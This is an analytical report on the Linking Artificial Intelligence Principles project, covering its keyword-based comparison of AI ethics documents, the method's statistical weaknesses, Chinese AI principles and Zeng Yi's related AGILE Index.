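# Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles (LAIP): Zeng Yi's comparison of AI principles from around the world

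## The spread of AI principles and the start of the project, 2016 to 2018

Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles (LAIP) is an online collection of AI principles documents and a method for comparing their wording. Yi Zeng, Enmeng Lu and Cunqing Huangfu, three researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, started it in 2018. Their short paper *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2018) introduced the project and compared 27 documents by keyword. They concluded that none of the documents was complete and that people should combine them instead of adopting any single one. The collection later grew to more than 100 documents, and other researchers have used it.

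An AI principles document is a published list of values or commitments meant to guide how people develop and use AI. Companies, ministries, professional societies and campaign groups have all written them, and the documents differ considerably in what they cover.

The Asilomar AI Principles are among the best known. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published them in January 2017. The 23 principles are grouped into research issues, ethics and values, and longer-term issues, and *Principles for AI* (Clarke, 2019) reprints them all. One principle is that people should have the right to access, manage and control the data they generate. Another would require developers to apply strict safety and control measures to any AI that can improve or copy itself.

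Google's principles, published in June 2018, are closer to a company policy. They list seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety, and a few applications, including weapons, that Google said it would not pursue. OpenAI's Charter, published two months earlier, is almost entirely about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals humans across most tasks. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-minded project that came close to building AGI first. Zeng and his co-authors treat AGI and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would exceed humans, as one topic, AGI/ASI.

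### Why the documents multiplied

According to the dates in the LAIP paper, two of its 27 documents come from 2016, 13 from 2017 and 12 from 2018. One team's collection is only a rough measure of how many AI principles were published, but the increase after 2016 is clear. In June 2019, a writer for the China technology news site TechNode joked in *Beijing AI Principles* (2019) that "almost everyone and their mother has published one by now".

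Roger Clarke, an Australian consultant who compiled a sourcebook of AI principles, attributes their spread to public alarm at technology suppliers' ambitious claims for AI. He says the suppliers, their customers and the associations that represent them then began to worry about regulation, and published principles to calm people down. Clarke points out that the documents impose no obligations and that nobody can enforce them. He adds that most come from, or depend heavily on, organisations with a stake in developing or using AI.

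The wish to head off regulation explains the company documents better than the rest. UNI Global Union, a federation of trade unions, published ten principles in December 2017 and was presumably not trying to head off regulation. Clarke himself counts several texts from public-interest advocates. The literature review *Ethics of AI* (2021) suggests that organisations want to manage the ethics of AI in a way that suits their own priorities, a broader motive that would cover both kinds of author. If that is right, the lists should differ according to who wrote them, which a comparison can check.

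### What a comparison is for

The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance describes the project's aim on its page *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*. Zeng's team wanted to find out how far the various sets of AI principles share values, how far they differ and how far they "complete each other". Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic ran a separate comparison at about the same time. Its question was slightly narrower: in *Introducing the Principled Artificial Intelligence Project*, Hilligoss (2019) asked whether the documents were "wildly divergent" or had enough in common to suggest emerging norms.

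In this report, convergence means that different documents name the same values, though the same value can mean different things in each. For example, the Asilomar list and the ethical guidelines of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence both have an item on privacy. The Asilomar item describes a right that people hold over their data, while the Japanese item describes a professional duty of the society's members to treat personal information properly and within the law. Counting the word "privacy" would show that both documents mention it, but would not show this difference.

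Gaps, the topics that a document or class of documents omits or seldom mentions, also need careful interpretation. The seven principles that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computer scientists, issued in January 2017 do not mention superintelligence. This is unlikely to be an oversight, since the principles concern algorithms that make decisions about individuals. Zeng and colleagues also acknowledge that low coverage of a topic may reflect a choice of emphasis rather than a failure to consider it.

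### The authors and their institutions

Zeng builds AI and writes about its ethics. He is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA), where he works on AI modelled on the brain. *Yi Zeng*, a profile from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, describes one of his projects as an architecture "towards Artificial General Intelligence" (AGI). AGI is therefore his own research goal as well as one of the topics he looks for in other people's documents.

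Zeng lists three affiliations on the 2018 paper: CASIA, the School of Artificial Intelligence at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the Berggruen Institute China Center at Peking University. Lu and Huangfu, who contributed equally, list only CASIA. Zeng was a fellow at the China centre of the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, from 2018 to 2020. According to the institute's *Yi Zeng*, his fellowship included analysing the global landscape of AI principles, so LAIP seems to be at least partly fellowship work. The paper also acknowledges support from a research centre on next-generation AI at China's Ministry of Science and Technology. Zeng has been an invited expert at that centre since 2018, according to *Advisory and Working Groups*, a page from his brain-modelling project, BrainCog.

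The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) probably joined LAIP after the project had started. China's science ministry and the Beijing city government set BAAI up in November 2018, according to DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020). Deng (2018), in *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean*, gives the day as 14 November. The LAIP paper followed within weeks, and BAAI does not appear in its affiliations or acknowledgements. By November 2020, Zeng was presenting LAIP's results under the names of both the Chinese Academy of Sciences and BAAI, as the slides of Zeng (2020), *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, show.

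The earliest dated link between Zeng and BAAI seems to be from May 2019, when BAAI led the release of the Beijing AI Principles, with Zeng as lead drafter. The state news agency Xinhua called him "BAAI director" in *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019). This was probably a loose reference to his post as director of BAAI's research centre on AI ethics, since Huang Tiejun had taken the top job as dean. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which CASIA hosts, presents LAIP online, so BAAI's connection with the project is mainly through Zeng.

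### The 27 documents

The team included only documents on the general governance of AI, which typically set out their authors' values item by item. These could be guidelines, codes or initiatives, as well as texts with "principles" in the title. The team excluded "traditional principles on robotics" and technically detailed discussions, including technical standards.

Clarke's sourcebook, which had reached 22 documents by April 2019, gives an idea of what these rules exclude. Fourteen of his entries come from bodies that LAIP also covers. The other eight include Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, a British standards guide to the ethical design of robots, and the European Parliament's 2016 recommendations on robotics, all of which the LAIP rules would keep out. However, LAIP also lacks the guiding principles on AI that the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet,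 published in April 2017, which look eligible. Zeng and his co-authors write that they had collected 27 proposals "to date", and they do not claim to have found everything.

They sorted the documents by type of publisher:

| Group | Number | Publishers or documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Academia, non-profits and NGOs | 13 | Asilomar AI Principles; IEEE (an engineers' association); ACM; Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence; Montreal Declaration; Stanford Human-Centered AI Initiative; Oren Etzioni's three rules; Harmonious AI Principles; The Public Voice; The Future Society; Partnership on AI; UNI Global Union; Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) |
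| Governments | 4 | Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (two); UK House of Lords; European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies |
| Industry | 10 | DeepMind; OpenAI; Google; Microsoft (two); IBM (two); Sage; SAP; Sony |

Each of these texts counts as one document, though they are very unequal. Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, set out his three rules in a newspaper opinion piece. He offered them as an update of Asimov's laws, so their inclusion is a little odd given the rule about robotics. One of the two Microsoft entries is a magazine essay by its chief executive, Satya Nadella. The House of Lords code came out of a long parliamentary inquiry.

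The sorting matters because the paper goes on to compare the three groups with each other. ITI is a trade association of technology companies, but the paper groups it with academia and the NGOs. It does the same with the Partnership on AI, which, as TechNode notes, Google, Facebook, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft founded in 2016. The paper puts OpenAI under industry, with a footnote recording that OpenAI called itself a non-profit. Clarke sorted differently and classed the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence as an industry association. Moving just ITI and the Partnership on AI to industry would shrink the first group to 11 and increase industry to 12. None of these choices is absurd, but any contrast between "academia" and "corporations" in this corpus partly depends on them.

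The government group is the weakest, because an average over its four texts gives little evidence about governments in general. One Japanese ministry wrote two of the texts, and it is the only arm of executive government in the group. The other two came from the House of Lords, a chamber of parliament, and the European Group on Ethics, a panel of independent advisers to the European Commission.

The corpus also contains no document from a Chinese company or the Chinese government, which is surprising in a study by Chinese researchers with Chinese state funding. Japan, by comparison, has four entries. The likeliest explanation is that there was little to collect, because the corpus includes only published, itemised texts. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had talked about AI principles at a conference in May 2018, and a Tencent executive did the same that December, but TechNode reported in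 June 2019 that neither company had published its principles. A later timeline of Chinese AI ethics by MERICS (2021), a German think tank on China, does include both sets. On the government side, the national expert group published its principles only in June 2019, the date of DigiChina's *Translation* (2019).

The comparison included one Chinese text, the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles of 2018. The LAIP paper credits it to the "HAIP Initiative" and gives a web address on CASIA's server, but the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Ethical Principles, Norms and Specifications* lists Zeng as the text's only author. Zeng was therefore comparing his own principles with 26 other documents, and readers of the paper could not easily have known this. His authorship does little harm to the rankings, since his text did not come first, but it matters more for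 the recommendations. One of the paper's three closing suggestions follows the approach of Zeng's own document in recommending a move from "human-centered" to "harmonious" design, which would take account of both humans and future AI "as cognitive living systems".

### Combining instead of choosing

The paper's main argument is that every document reflects the perspective of the people who wrote it and so leaves out something that others include. Zeng and his co-authors see these omissions as mostly differences of emphasis, so the documents can fill each other's gaps. They therefore recommend linking the lists and working them into a comprehensive framework, rather than adopting one list as it stands. Zeng repeated this view in his 2020 slides, where he wrote that principle proposals "should not compete with each other".

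Clarke's work gives the first step some independent support. He merged 30 sets of principles, the 22 on AI and eight more on information technology generally, into a list of 50, and then scored each AI document by how many of the 50 it reflected at least modestly. The Asilomar principles scored 11, the Japanese society's guidelines 7 and the ACM's principles 5. The scores are low partly because the procedure compares each document with the combined principles of all 30 sets. Still, Asilomar's score suggests how much even a long list can leave out. Clarke's list also shows that principles can be merged by hand.

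It is less clear whether the result is coherent. One document can fill gaps in another when they cover different topics, but not when they conflict. The IEEE document recommended that, for the foreseeable future, AI systems should always be subordinate to human judgement and should not have rights equal to human rights. The Japanese society's guidelines contain a clause under which AI that abides by them could become "a member or a quasi-member of society". These provisions may be compatible, since the Japanese clause does not mention equal rights, but someone would still have to decide what quasi-membership means after linking the two texts. Zeng and colleagues quote both passages as signs of the field's diversity but do not say how a comprehensive framework should treat them.

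Merging the lists also cannot add a concern that all of them omit. Clarke says that most of the sources come from or rely on organisations with an interest in AI, and that most involved little or no effective engagement with advocates for the public. If that is right, any concern that none of those organisations wrote down will be missing from the combined framework.

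## How the 2018 comparison worked and what it found

Zeng and his co-authors compared the 27 documents by searching them for words, rather than by hand coding, in which people read each document and label its passages by theme. A word search applies the same rule to every text and is easy to repeat when somebody adds a document. However, it doesn't show what an author meant by a word, and it misses ideas expressed in other words.

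### From ten topics to lists of words

The team chose ten topics: humanity, collaboration, share, fairness, transparency, privacy, security, safety, accountability and AGI/ASI. "Share" is about spreading the benefits of AI widely. "Safety" mostly covers harm that AI systems cause through their own behaviour, while "security" mostly covers protecting them from attack. The team picked keywords for the topics by hand, then used a computer to find related words.

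For this they used word2vec, a method that researchers at Google published in 2013. Word2vec represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers. Training on a large body of text gradually adjusts the vectors so that they better predict which words occur near each other. Words that appear in similar contexts, such as "doctor" and "physician", end up with similar vectors. The training text for LAIP was news.

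The team measured the closeness of two words by cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. For vectors a and b with n numbers each, the formula is:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (√(a₁² + … + aₙ²) × √(b₁² + … + bₙ²))

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The length of the vectors does not affect the result.

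In an invented example with two numbers per word (real vectors usually have hundreds), suppose "accountability" is (3, 4) and "responsibility" is (4, 3). The top of the fraction is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. Both vectors have length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. If "bookkeeping" is (0, 1), its similarity to "accountability" is 4/5, or 0.80. If "answerable" is (1, 0), its similarity to "accountability" is 3/5, or 0.60.

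The team went down the list of candidates, starting with the most similar, and stopped at the first word whose meaning plainly deviated from the topic. In the invented example, they would keep "responsibility", stop at "bookkeeping", and so miss "answerable", although it belongs with accountability. The expansion did add "responsibility" to the real accountability list, according to Dotan's *The Proliferation of AI Ethics Principles* (2021).

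Using judgement to decide where to stop is reasonable, since no single similarity score is likely to separate relevant from irrelevant words for every topic. But another team using the same vectors could produce different lists and therefore somewhat different results.

Word2vec also has only one vector for each spelling, however many meanings the word has. Zeng and his co-authors acknowledge that some words have several meanings, and they give "race", "self-improvement" and "transparency" as examples. "Race" can refer to ethnicity or to a competition between developers. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) use "transparency" in two ways within a few lines. One principle is that there should be a culture of transparency among researchers, and another is that people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm. A word search counts both as the same topic.

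### Topic coverage and the two rankings

A document's topic coverage is the share of the ten topics that it mentions at least once. Zeng's Harmonious AI Principles mention eight, so their coverage is 80%.

The paper also ranks the documents by keywords, and a document can rank higher on this measure by using several terms for the same topic. The two rankings sometimes differ. The Harmonious AI Principles come only 16th of 27 on keywords, presumably because they touch on most of the topics but use few of the listed words for each. SAP, the German software company, comes 10th on keywords but joint 14th on topics.

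The wording of SAP's 2018 principles suggests what happened, and the table compares it with Asilomar's. The matches come from reading the two texts and are not the LAIP team's own tally.

| Topic | Wording in the Asilomar principles | Wording in SAP's principles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity | "human dignity", "all of humanity" | "Human Rights", "human-centered" |
| Collaboration | "cooperation" | "collaboration", "partnership" |
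| Share | "shared broadly" | none |
| Fairness | "fair" | "bias", "discrimination" |
| Transparency | "transparency" | "transparency" |
| Privacy | "privacy" | "privacy" |
| Security | "secure", "hacked" | "security" |
| Safety | "safety" | "safety" |
| Accountability | "responsibility" | none |
| AGI/ASI | "superintelligence" | none |

SAP's principles apparently cover seven of the ten topics, leaving out share, accountability and AGI/ASI. They mention the other topics often enough to score well on keywords.

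Two of the three omissions look doubtful to a human reader. In its last principle, SAP asks how society may need to change its "means of economic redistribution", which is the subject of the share topic even though the word "share" doesn't appear. SAP also promises customers and users the means to oversee and control its systems, which is at least close to accountability. Counting both could give SAP nine topics, though a stricter reader might object that SAP lists redistribution among questions for wider debate and promises nothing about it.

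A search for "safety" can also make the opposite error by counting an unrelated use of the word. In the same text, SAP mentions "social safety" next to redistribution and economic development, where it clearly means something like a welfare system. The document also has a principle on safety standards, so it would still be correctly marked as covering safety, but the extra match could affect a count of how often each topic comes up.

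Small differences in topic coverage are not very informative. Scores can only range from zero to ten topics, so ties among the 27 documents are common, and one extra word can move a document several places. Long documents also have more opportunities to mention each topic at least once. Coverage isn't adjusted for length, although the corpus includes both Etzioni's three rules and the IEEE's long guidelines.

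Document length could also affect comparisons between types of publisher. Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, found that company documents averaged 14 pages, compared with 39 for public bodies and 46 for NGOs. Their collection was larger than LAIP's and included long policy strategies, so these averages do not apply directly to LAIP's corpus.

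The gaps that LAIP identifies also depend on the ten topics its team chose. None of the topics is specifically about the environment or jobs, even though UNI Global Union, the federation of trade unions, wrote its principles with workers in mind.

### Is any document complete?

One document in the corpus covers all ten topics. It is probably the Asilomar principles, since their text has wording that fits every topic. They barely cover fairness, though. The only fairness word is "fair", in a research question about making legal systems "more fair and efficient". None of the 23 principles calls for AI systems themselves to be fair or to avoid bias.

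This full score means that one document covers every topic in the paper's comparison. The paper's conclusion that no document is complete therefore has to rest on finer distinctions, such as the keywords within each topic or the views that only one document expresses.

In his 2020 slides, which covered a larger collection, Zeng reported that no document covered more than 70% of the "finer topics". That is more consistent with the original conclusion, but coverage depends heavily on how one divides up the subject. A document can cover all ten broad topics, yet if each were split into enough parts, no document of ordinary length could cover every part. The finding that no document is complete is therefore fairly weak, and it is more useful to know which topics are missing.

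The clearest gap is AGI/ASI, which most of the documents omit. The word search does not seem to explain this gap, because Schiff and colleagues coded 112 documents by hand and also found AGI among the least covered topics. The documents they found that did discuss AGI and existential threats largely argued that these concerns were uncertain or unrealistic. LAIP's scoring counts superintelligence as covered whether a document dismisses it or asks developers to prepare for it.

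The same problem affects the more familiar topics. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, a 2020 paper on how organisations apply such documents, describes high-level principles as often vague and open to many interpretations. Its examples include Google's "Be built and tested for safety". SAP goes a little further and says that its software is tested in real-world scenarios. Topic coverage gives both documents the same credit for safety and cannot show whether either company does the testing.

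### Differences between types of publisher

The paper also compares how often its three groups of publishers bring up each topic. Dotan, a philosopher who works on AI ethics, summarises the results as follows:

| Group | Leading topics | More than other groups | Less than other groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Industry (10 documents) | Humanity, collaboration, fairness, transparency, safety | Collaboration, AGI/ASI | Privacy, security |
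| Governments (4) | Privacy, security, humanity | | Accountability |
| Academia, non-profits and NGOs (13) | Humanity, privacy, accountability | Humanity | Collaboration |

The paper reports that the difference in accountability between governments and the academic group is statistically significant. This usually means that the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least that large if there were no real difference.

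It is hard to know how much weight this deserves. Ten topics and three pairs of groups allow 30 tests. If the groups did not differ on any topic, about 1.5 tests would still have a p-value below 0.05 on average. The paper reports no correction for multiple testing.

The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here that gives about 0.0017, which is very hard to meet with groups this small. Even if all ten companies mentioned a topic more often than any of the four governments, a rank-based test would give a p-value of 2/1,001, or about 0.0020, which is above the threshold. The accountability comparison involves 4 and 13 documents, and an equally complete separation there would pass, at 2/2,380, or about 0.0008. A single swap in the ranking would raise the p-value to 4/2,380, just above the threshold.

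The Bonferroni correction is strict, and differences that failed it could still be real. With only four government texts, a comparison can easily miss real differences or produce false ones. The tests also treat the documents as independent, although one Japanese ministry wrote two of the four government texts. The results are best read as a description of these 27 documents and only weak evidence about governments or companies in general.

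According to Dotan's summary, companies mention AGI far more than the other groups do. Much of this difference may come from OpenAI's Charter, which focuses on AGI and is one of only ten documents in the industry group. If the team had grouped it with the non-profits, the difference might have shrunk or reversed.

The frequency of "collaboration" among companies also needs some interpretation, because the comparison counts different things as collaboration. SAP uses this and related words for how its own design teams work, for joint work with industry, and for industry and society preparing people for an AI economy. It also mentions a research partnership with universities. The Asilomar principles call for competing developers to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, which could demand more of a company.

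### Guesses about motives

Zeng and his co-authors suggest that publishers may say less about topics that are sensitive for them. According to Dotan, they think this could explain why companies say less about privacy and security, governments about accountability, and academia about collaboration. Dotan uses the suggestion in her own argument that AI principles might reflect the interests of the institutions that write them.

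The idea is plausible for privacy, since many of the companies in the corpus depend on personal data. But word counts are not evidence of motive, and other explanations fit them equally well. For example, a company may cover privacy in a separate policy, and a government advisory panel may think accountability should be left to legislation. The idea could also be made to fit the opposite result. If companies had mentioned privacy most, one could say they did so because it was sensitive and they wanted to reassure the public.

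The paper's counts do not support the related claim that industry neglects safety. Dotan lists safety among the leading topics for companies, and SAP and Google each have a principle that names it. Companies mention security less, which is easy to confuse with safety. They might still neglect safety in practice, but evidence of that would have to come from their conduct.

### Views that only one document holds

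Besides its counts, the paper presents passages that express unusual views, including the Japanese society's clause on AI as a quasi-member of society and the IEEE's insistence on human judgement. Another passage, from the Montreal Declaration, calls for AI to promote the well-being of all sentient creatures, which would include many animals. The paper also cites IBM's 2017 principles, in which the company said its cognitive systems would not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency.

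These passages are arguably better evidence for the paper's main thesis than the rankings. They show that documents covering similar topics can contain quite different ideas about what AI is and whom it should benefit. They also add to the conflicts that a combined framework would have to resolve. If IBM is right about consciousness and agency, there is little reason to prepare for AI as a member of society. A combined document could present both positions as possible, but it would then give developers less guidance than either source.

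### What the authors recommend

Besides combining the documents, the paper recommends paying more attention to AGI/ASI in the long term. The counts show that most documents omit the topic, but they can't show that the omission is a mistake. That would require a separate argument that AGI is possible and that its risks call for early preparation. Principle 21 of the Asilomar list is a conditional version of this argument, under which planning should be proportional to a risk's expected impact. By that reasoning, even an unlikely catastrophe can justify some work now, though not necessarily by every organization that publishes principles.

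Zeng continued to work on this recommendation. He was lead drafter of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), which encourage continuous research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence. In an interview in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he discussed why safety should be the top priority as companies and research institutes race towards such systems.

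The recommendation to move from "human-centered" to "harmonious" design depends much less on the comparison. None of the ten topics covers the interests of animals or AI systems, so the counts cannot show how many documents consider them. The human-centred language that the authors want to move beyond even counts towards the humanity topic. The recommendation depends instead on the philosophical view that future AI could be a "cognitive living system" whose relationship with humans matters for both sides, so a reader who thinks of AI as a tool could accept every count in the paper and still reject it.

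The research centre that presents LAIP online later published a fuller statement of the idea, *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (2023). The document describes a society that includes humans, animals, plants and possibly living AI, and is open to further forms of life. It also connects how humans treat other species with the prospect of new forms of life that match or exceed human intelligence.

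## The growing database and its Chinese documents, 2019 onward

The LAIP website lets readers make their own comparisons, which Zeng and colleagues describe as working at the level of keywords, topics and paragraphs. A reader can search the whole collection for a term, or start with a paragraph from one document and get a list of similar paragraphs from others. The paragraph search makes up for some of the weaknesses of counting words because it shows how each publisher uses a shared term such as "privacy".

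The team stores the links between documents in RDF and OWL, two standard formats for publishing data on the web. RDF expresses each fact as a subject, a relation and an object (for example, "Asilomar principle 12", "mentions", "privacy"). OWL defines the categories and relations that these statements use. Other programs can then read the links without interpreting the documents' prose.

### From 27 documents to more than 100

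The collection had 27 documents in December 2018. According to Zeng's slides, it had at least 76 by the end of October 2020. *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* (Younas, 2025) describes a database of over 100 documents.

Growth seems to have slowed. The team added about 49 documents in the first 22 months, or roughly two a month. If "over 100" means only slightly over, the team added fewer than one every two months from then until May 2025. Organisations may have been publishing fewer general principles, or the team may have been searching less actively.

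The platform was probably still in use in 2025, when *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI*, a comparison of AI governance in several jurisdictions, described it in the present tense. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance also lists it on its *Projects* page, but the page is undated. It is unclear whether the team is still adding documents in 2026.

### The 70% figure

One document had a full score in 2018, but in 2020 Zeng found that no document covered more than 70% of the "finer topics". The measure must have changed, because adding documents to a collection cannot lower its highest score, so the two results are not directly comparable.

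If the team had split each of the ten topics into three, a document that mentioned two of the three parts of every topic would still score 100% on the old measure, but only 67% (20 out of 30) on the new one. Zeng's slides do not list the finer topics or give their number, so readers cannot convert one figure into the other. The team may also have added topics. Younas's reading of the project's keywords includes sustainability, which was not one of the ten topics in 2018.

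The 70% figure also doesn't support Zeng's view that the documents complete each other, because the highest score of any single document doesn't show whether the documents omit different things. A better test would be to count how many of the finer topics appear in at least one document.

### The Chinese documents

The only Chinese text in the 2018 corpus was Zeng's own Harmonious AI Principles. Younas names China, Baidu and Tencent among the sources of the later collection but does not list the individual texts. The later collection very likely includes the Beijing AI Principles and China's national governance principles, since Zeng helped to write both and they are the kind of general, itemised document that LAIP collects. It is less certain that the team added the principles of Megvii, a facial-recognition company, or a pledge that an industry alliance drafted, though both would fit the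 2018 rules.

Most of these texts appeared less than a year apart. In late 2018 Tencent's chief executive, Pony Ma, proposed a framework called ARCC (available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable), according to the World Economic Forum (2019). The Tencent Research Institute later explained each word in more detail. The Beijing AI Principles followed on 25 May 2019.

On 31 May the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance published its draft Joint Pledge for comment. DigiChina, which translated the pledge, calls the alliance "pseudo-official" because a think tank under the industry ministry led its launch. The alliance's members include Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. An expert committee of the science ministry issued the national principles on 17 June, and the Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019), posted an English version. Megvii (2019) published its principles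 on 8 July.

| Text | Humans and AI | Human control | More advanced AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tencent's ARCC | "Human-computer symbiosis" | "Effective control by humans" | AGI/ASI should serve humanity's interests |
| Beijing AI Principles | "Optimizing Symbiosis" | Continuous work on controllability | Research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence |
| Joint Pledge (draft) | AI must not weaken or replace humanity's position | Humans can promptly take over a system | Research on AI's potential risks in general |
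| National principles | "human-machine harmony" | Continuous work on controllability | Research on the risks of a "higher level of AI" |
| Megvii's principles | AI should not "trample on human autonomy" | Humans can oversee decisions and intervene | None |

All five texts cover privacy, bias and the safety or reliability of AI systems, as many Western documents do. Megvii's promise not to weaponise its technology resembles Google's promise not to pursue weapons. MERICS's *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* (2021) finds that key parts of the national principles closely resemble EU guidelines, and takes this as a sign that Chinese researchers were already looking to European work. Baidu's principles came later. According to the investment manager Federated Hermes, Baidu announced four principles in its 2020 report on environmental and social issues, with safety and controllability as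 the highest.

The documents also differ in emphasis. The Beijing, alliance and national texts all oppose monopolies over data or platforms, which the Asilomar principles do not mention. The national principles also call for "agile governance", meaning that regulators should detect and resolve problems quickly as the technology changes. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019) says this may be new, though it notes that an EU expert group also wrote of "agile policy-making".

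TechNode's *Beijing AI principles a step in the right direction* (2019) compares the Beijing text with the principles released a few days earlier by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. TechNode found the Beijing text more substantial because it has separate sections on research, use and governance and acknowledges the risks of AGI. But it thought both texts lacked concrete steps for putting the principles into practice.

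### What "harmony" means

Harmony is the most noticeable difference from the Western texts, but it is not in all of the Chinese ones. It comes first in the national principles. In the Beijing principles it is part of a clause on cooperation between countries, disciplines and organisations. The word is not in the Joint Pledge, which commits its signatories to "human-centeredness", the approach that the LAIP paper argued for moving beyond.

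Zeng traces harmony to Confucius in his slides, which include the motto "Be in Harmony, yet be different!" He also places it alongside the Japanese idea of *wa* and the African philosophy of Ubuntu, so he does not present it as uniquely Chinese.

MERICS is more suspicious and suggests that human-machine harmony may indicate an intention to prepare society for more monitoring. This interpretation depends on the government's 2017 AI plan, which calls for stronger "public opinion guidance". Both accounts could be right, since a ministry may accept a term for different reasons from the person who proposed it.

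Political vocabulary also causes problems for a word search. The national principles call for "ensuring social security and respecting human rights". According to MERICS, the first phrase refers to stability and to collective well-being as the Communist Party defines it, and the second does not imply support for liberal democratic values. The word "security" appears nowhere else in the English version, so LAIP's 2018 method would mark the document as covering security because of a phrase about social stability.

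### Zeng as compiler and drafter

The LAIP paper had recommended long-term planning for AGI/ASI and a move towards "harmonious" principles. About six months later, both ideas appeared in some form in the Beijing AI Principles, for which Zeng was the lead drafter.

The Beijing clause on long-term planning closely matches the paper. It calls for "strategic designs" to keep AI beneficial, and the paper had recommended "long-term strategic design". The clause on harmony is a weaker match. It covers sharing experience of governance and avoiding a "malicious AI race". It mentions "Optimizing Symbiosis" but, unlike the paper, does not describe future AI as a living system. Elsewhere the principles include the conventional human-centred aim that AI research should "serve humanity".

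Zeng was also one of the main drafters of the national principles, according to his Leverhulme Centre profile. Their final clause calls for research on the risks of more advanced AI, to ensure that AI "will always be beneficial for human society". The Beijing text ends almost identically, with "society and nature" in place of "human society". But the national text does not use the terms AGI or superintelligence, the only ones the LAIP team chose by hand for the topic. Zeng's method would therefore probably show a gap on AGI/ASI in the national principles, even though they call for much of what his paper recommended.

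Zeng is the only documented connection between the LAIP paper and these texts. The drafting account that accompanies the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* does not mention LAIP. Surveying other people's documents may have influenced what he wrote, or he may have brought the same convictions to both projects. The second explanation seems more likely for the idea of harmony, because he had written the Harmonious AI Principles before the survey came out. Other people may also have proposed or changed the clauses, since MERICS describes the Beijing text as the result of discussions among universities and companies.

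The larger collection therefore probably includes more of Zeng's own work than the 2018 corpus did. Listing these documents is reasonable, since a global database without China's main AI principles would be worse. The texts are public, so anyone can check a comparison against them.

The greater risk is in the interpretation, because whoever chooses the topics may unintentionally favour the concerns he writes into his own documents. Zeng has also promoted the national principles, presenting their concepts as "China's vision for the development of next-generation AI" and as the country's policy for global cooperation (Zeng, 2021). Readers can allow for this possible bias if they know which documents Zeng helped to draft and how the team defined its topics.

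### Principles and practice

MERICS finds a large gap between Chinese AI principles and what the government and companies do. It says other countries have the same problem, but that the gap is especially wide in China because the party-state puts political security above individual rights. Companies have conflicting incentives, since the government supports them and is often a major customer for surveillance products.

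In its principles, Megvii promises human oversight and products available to everyone regardless of race. It was one of the few companies to set up an ethics committee, but one of the listed members said he had never joined. MERICS also links Megvii to developing software for tracking ethnic minorities, which a comparison of the texts of AI principles would not reveal.

Some of the evidence MERICS presents is positive. It counts about a dozen policies, standards and assessment criteria for AI in healthcare, and describes a citizen who won a lawsuit against a Hangzhou wildlife park over its use of facial recognition. However, it says the rules on personal data restrict companies while leaving the government almost free to collect data for public security. MERICS wrote the report for European policymakers in 2021, so it does not cover every later change.

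The science ministry's committee issued another set of ethical norms in September 2021. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the norms specify no punishments or means of enforcement.

Some recent Chinese pledges are narrower. In December 2025, eight platform companies signed one with Beijing's consumer association after a three-month investigation raised concerns about misleading marketing and undisclosed AI-generated presenters, according to MLex's *Chinese platforms sign first responsible-AI pledge after probe flags oversight gaps* (2025). TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) reports that Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and 28 other companies were the first to sign a pact on how AI agents handle personal data.

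These pledges are still self-regulation, but outsiders can more easily check whether a company discloses that a presenter is AI-generated than whether it promotes harmony. The pledges are probably too specific for LAIP, and a shift towards such commitments could be one reason the database has grown more slowly.

### Scoring countries instead of texts

Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, who wrote the LAIP paper, now also work on an index that scores countries. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) assesses 40 countries, up from 14 in the first edition of February 2024. Younas is also a co-author. The index has 43 indicators under four "pillars": the level of AI development, the governance environment, governance instruments and the effectiveness of governance.

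The indicators range from patents to survey answers, so the team has to put them on a common scale. Its basic formula is:

score = 25 × (x − μ) / σ + 50

x is a country's figure, μ is the average for all countries, and σ measures how widely the figures vary (presumably the standard deviation, though the index's term is "variance"). A country with an average figure scores 50, and one a standard deviation above average scores 75. The team limits scores to between 0 and 100, then averages the indicators to get each pillar's score and the pillars to get the total. On indicators that use this formula, a country's score can fall just because other countries have improved.

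Some of the other indicators are closer to LAIP's method. A country gets 100 points if its national AI strategy addresses ethics and none if it does not, however good the ethical content is. The team also counts a research paper as AI governance research if its title contains words such as "privacy" or "transparency".

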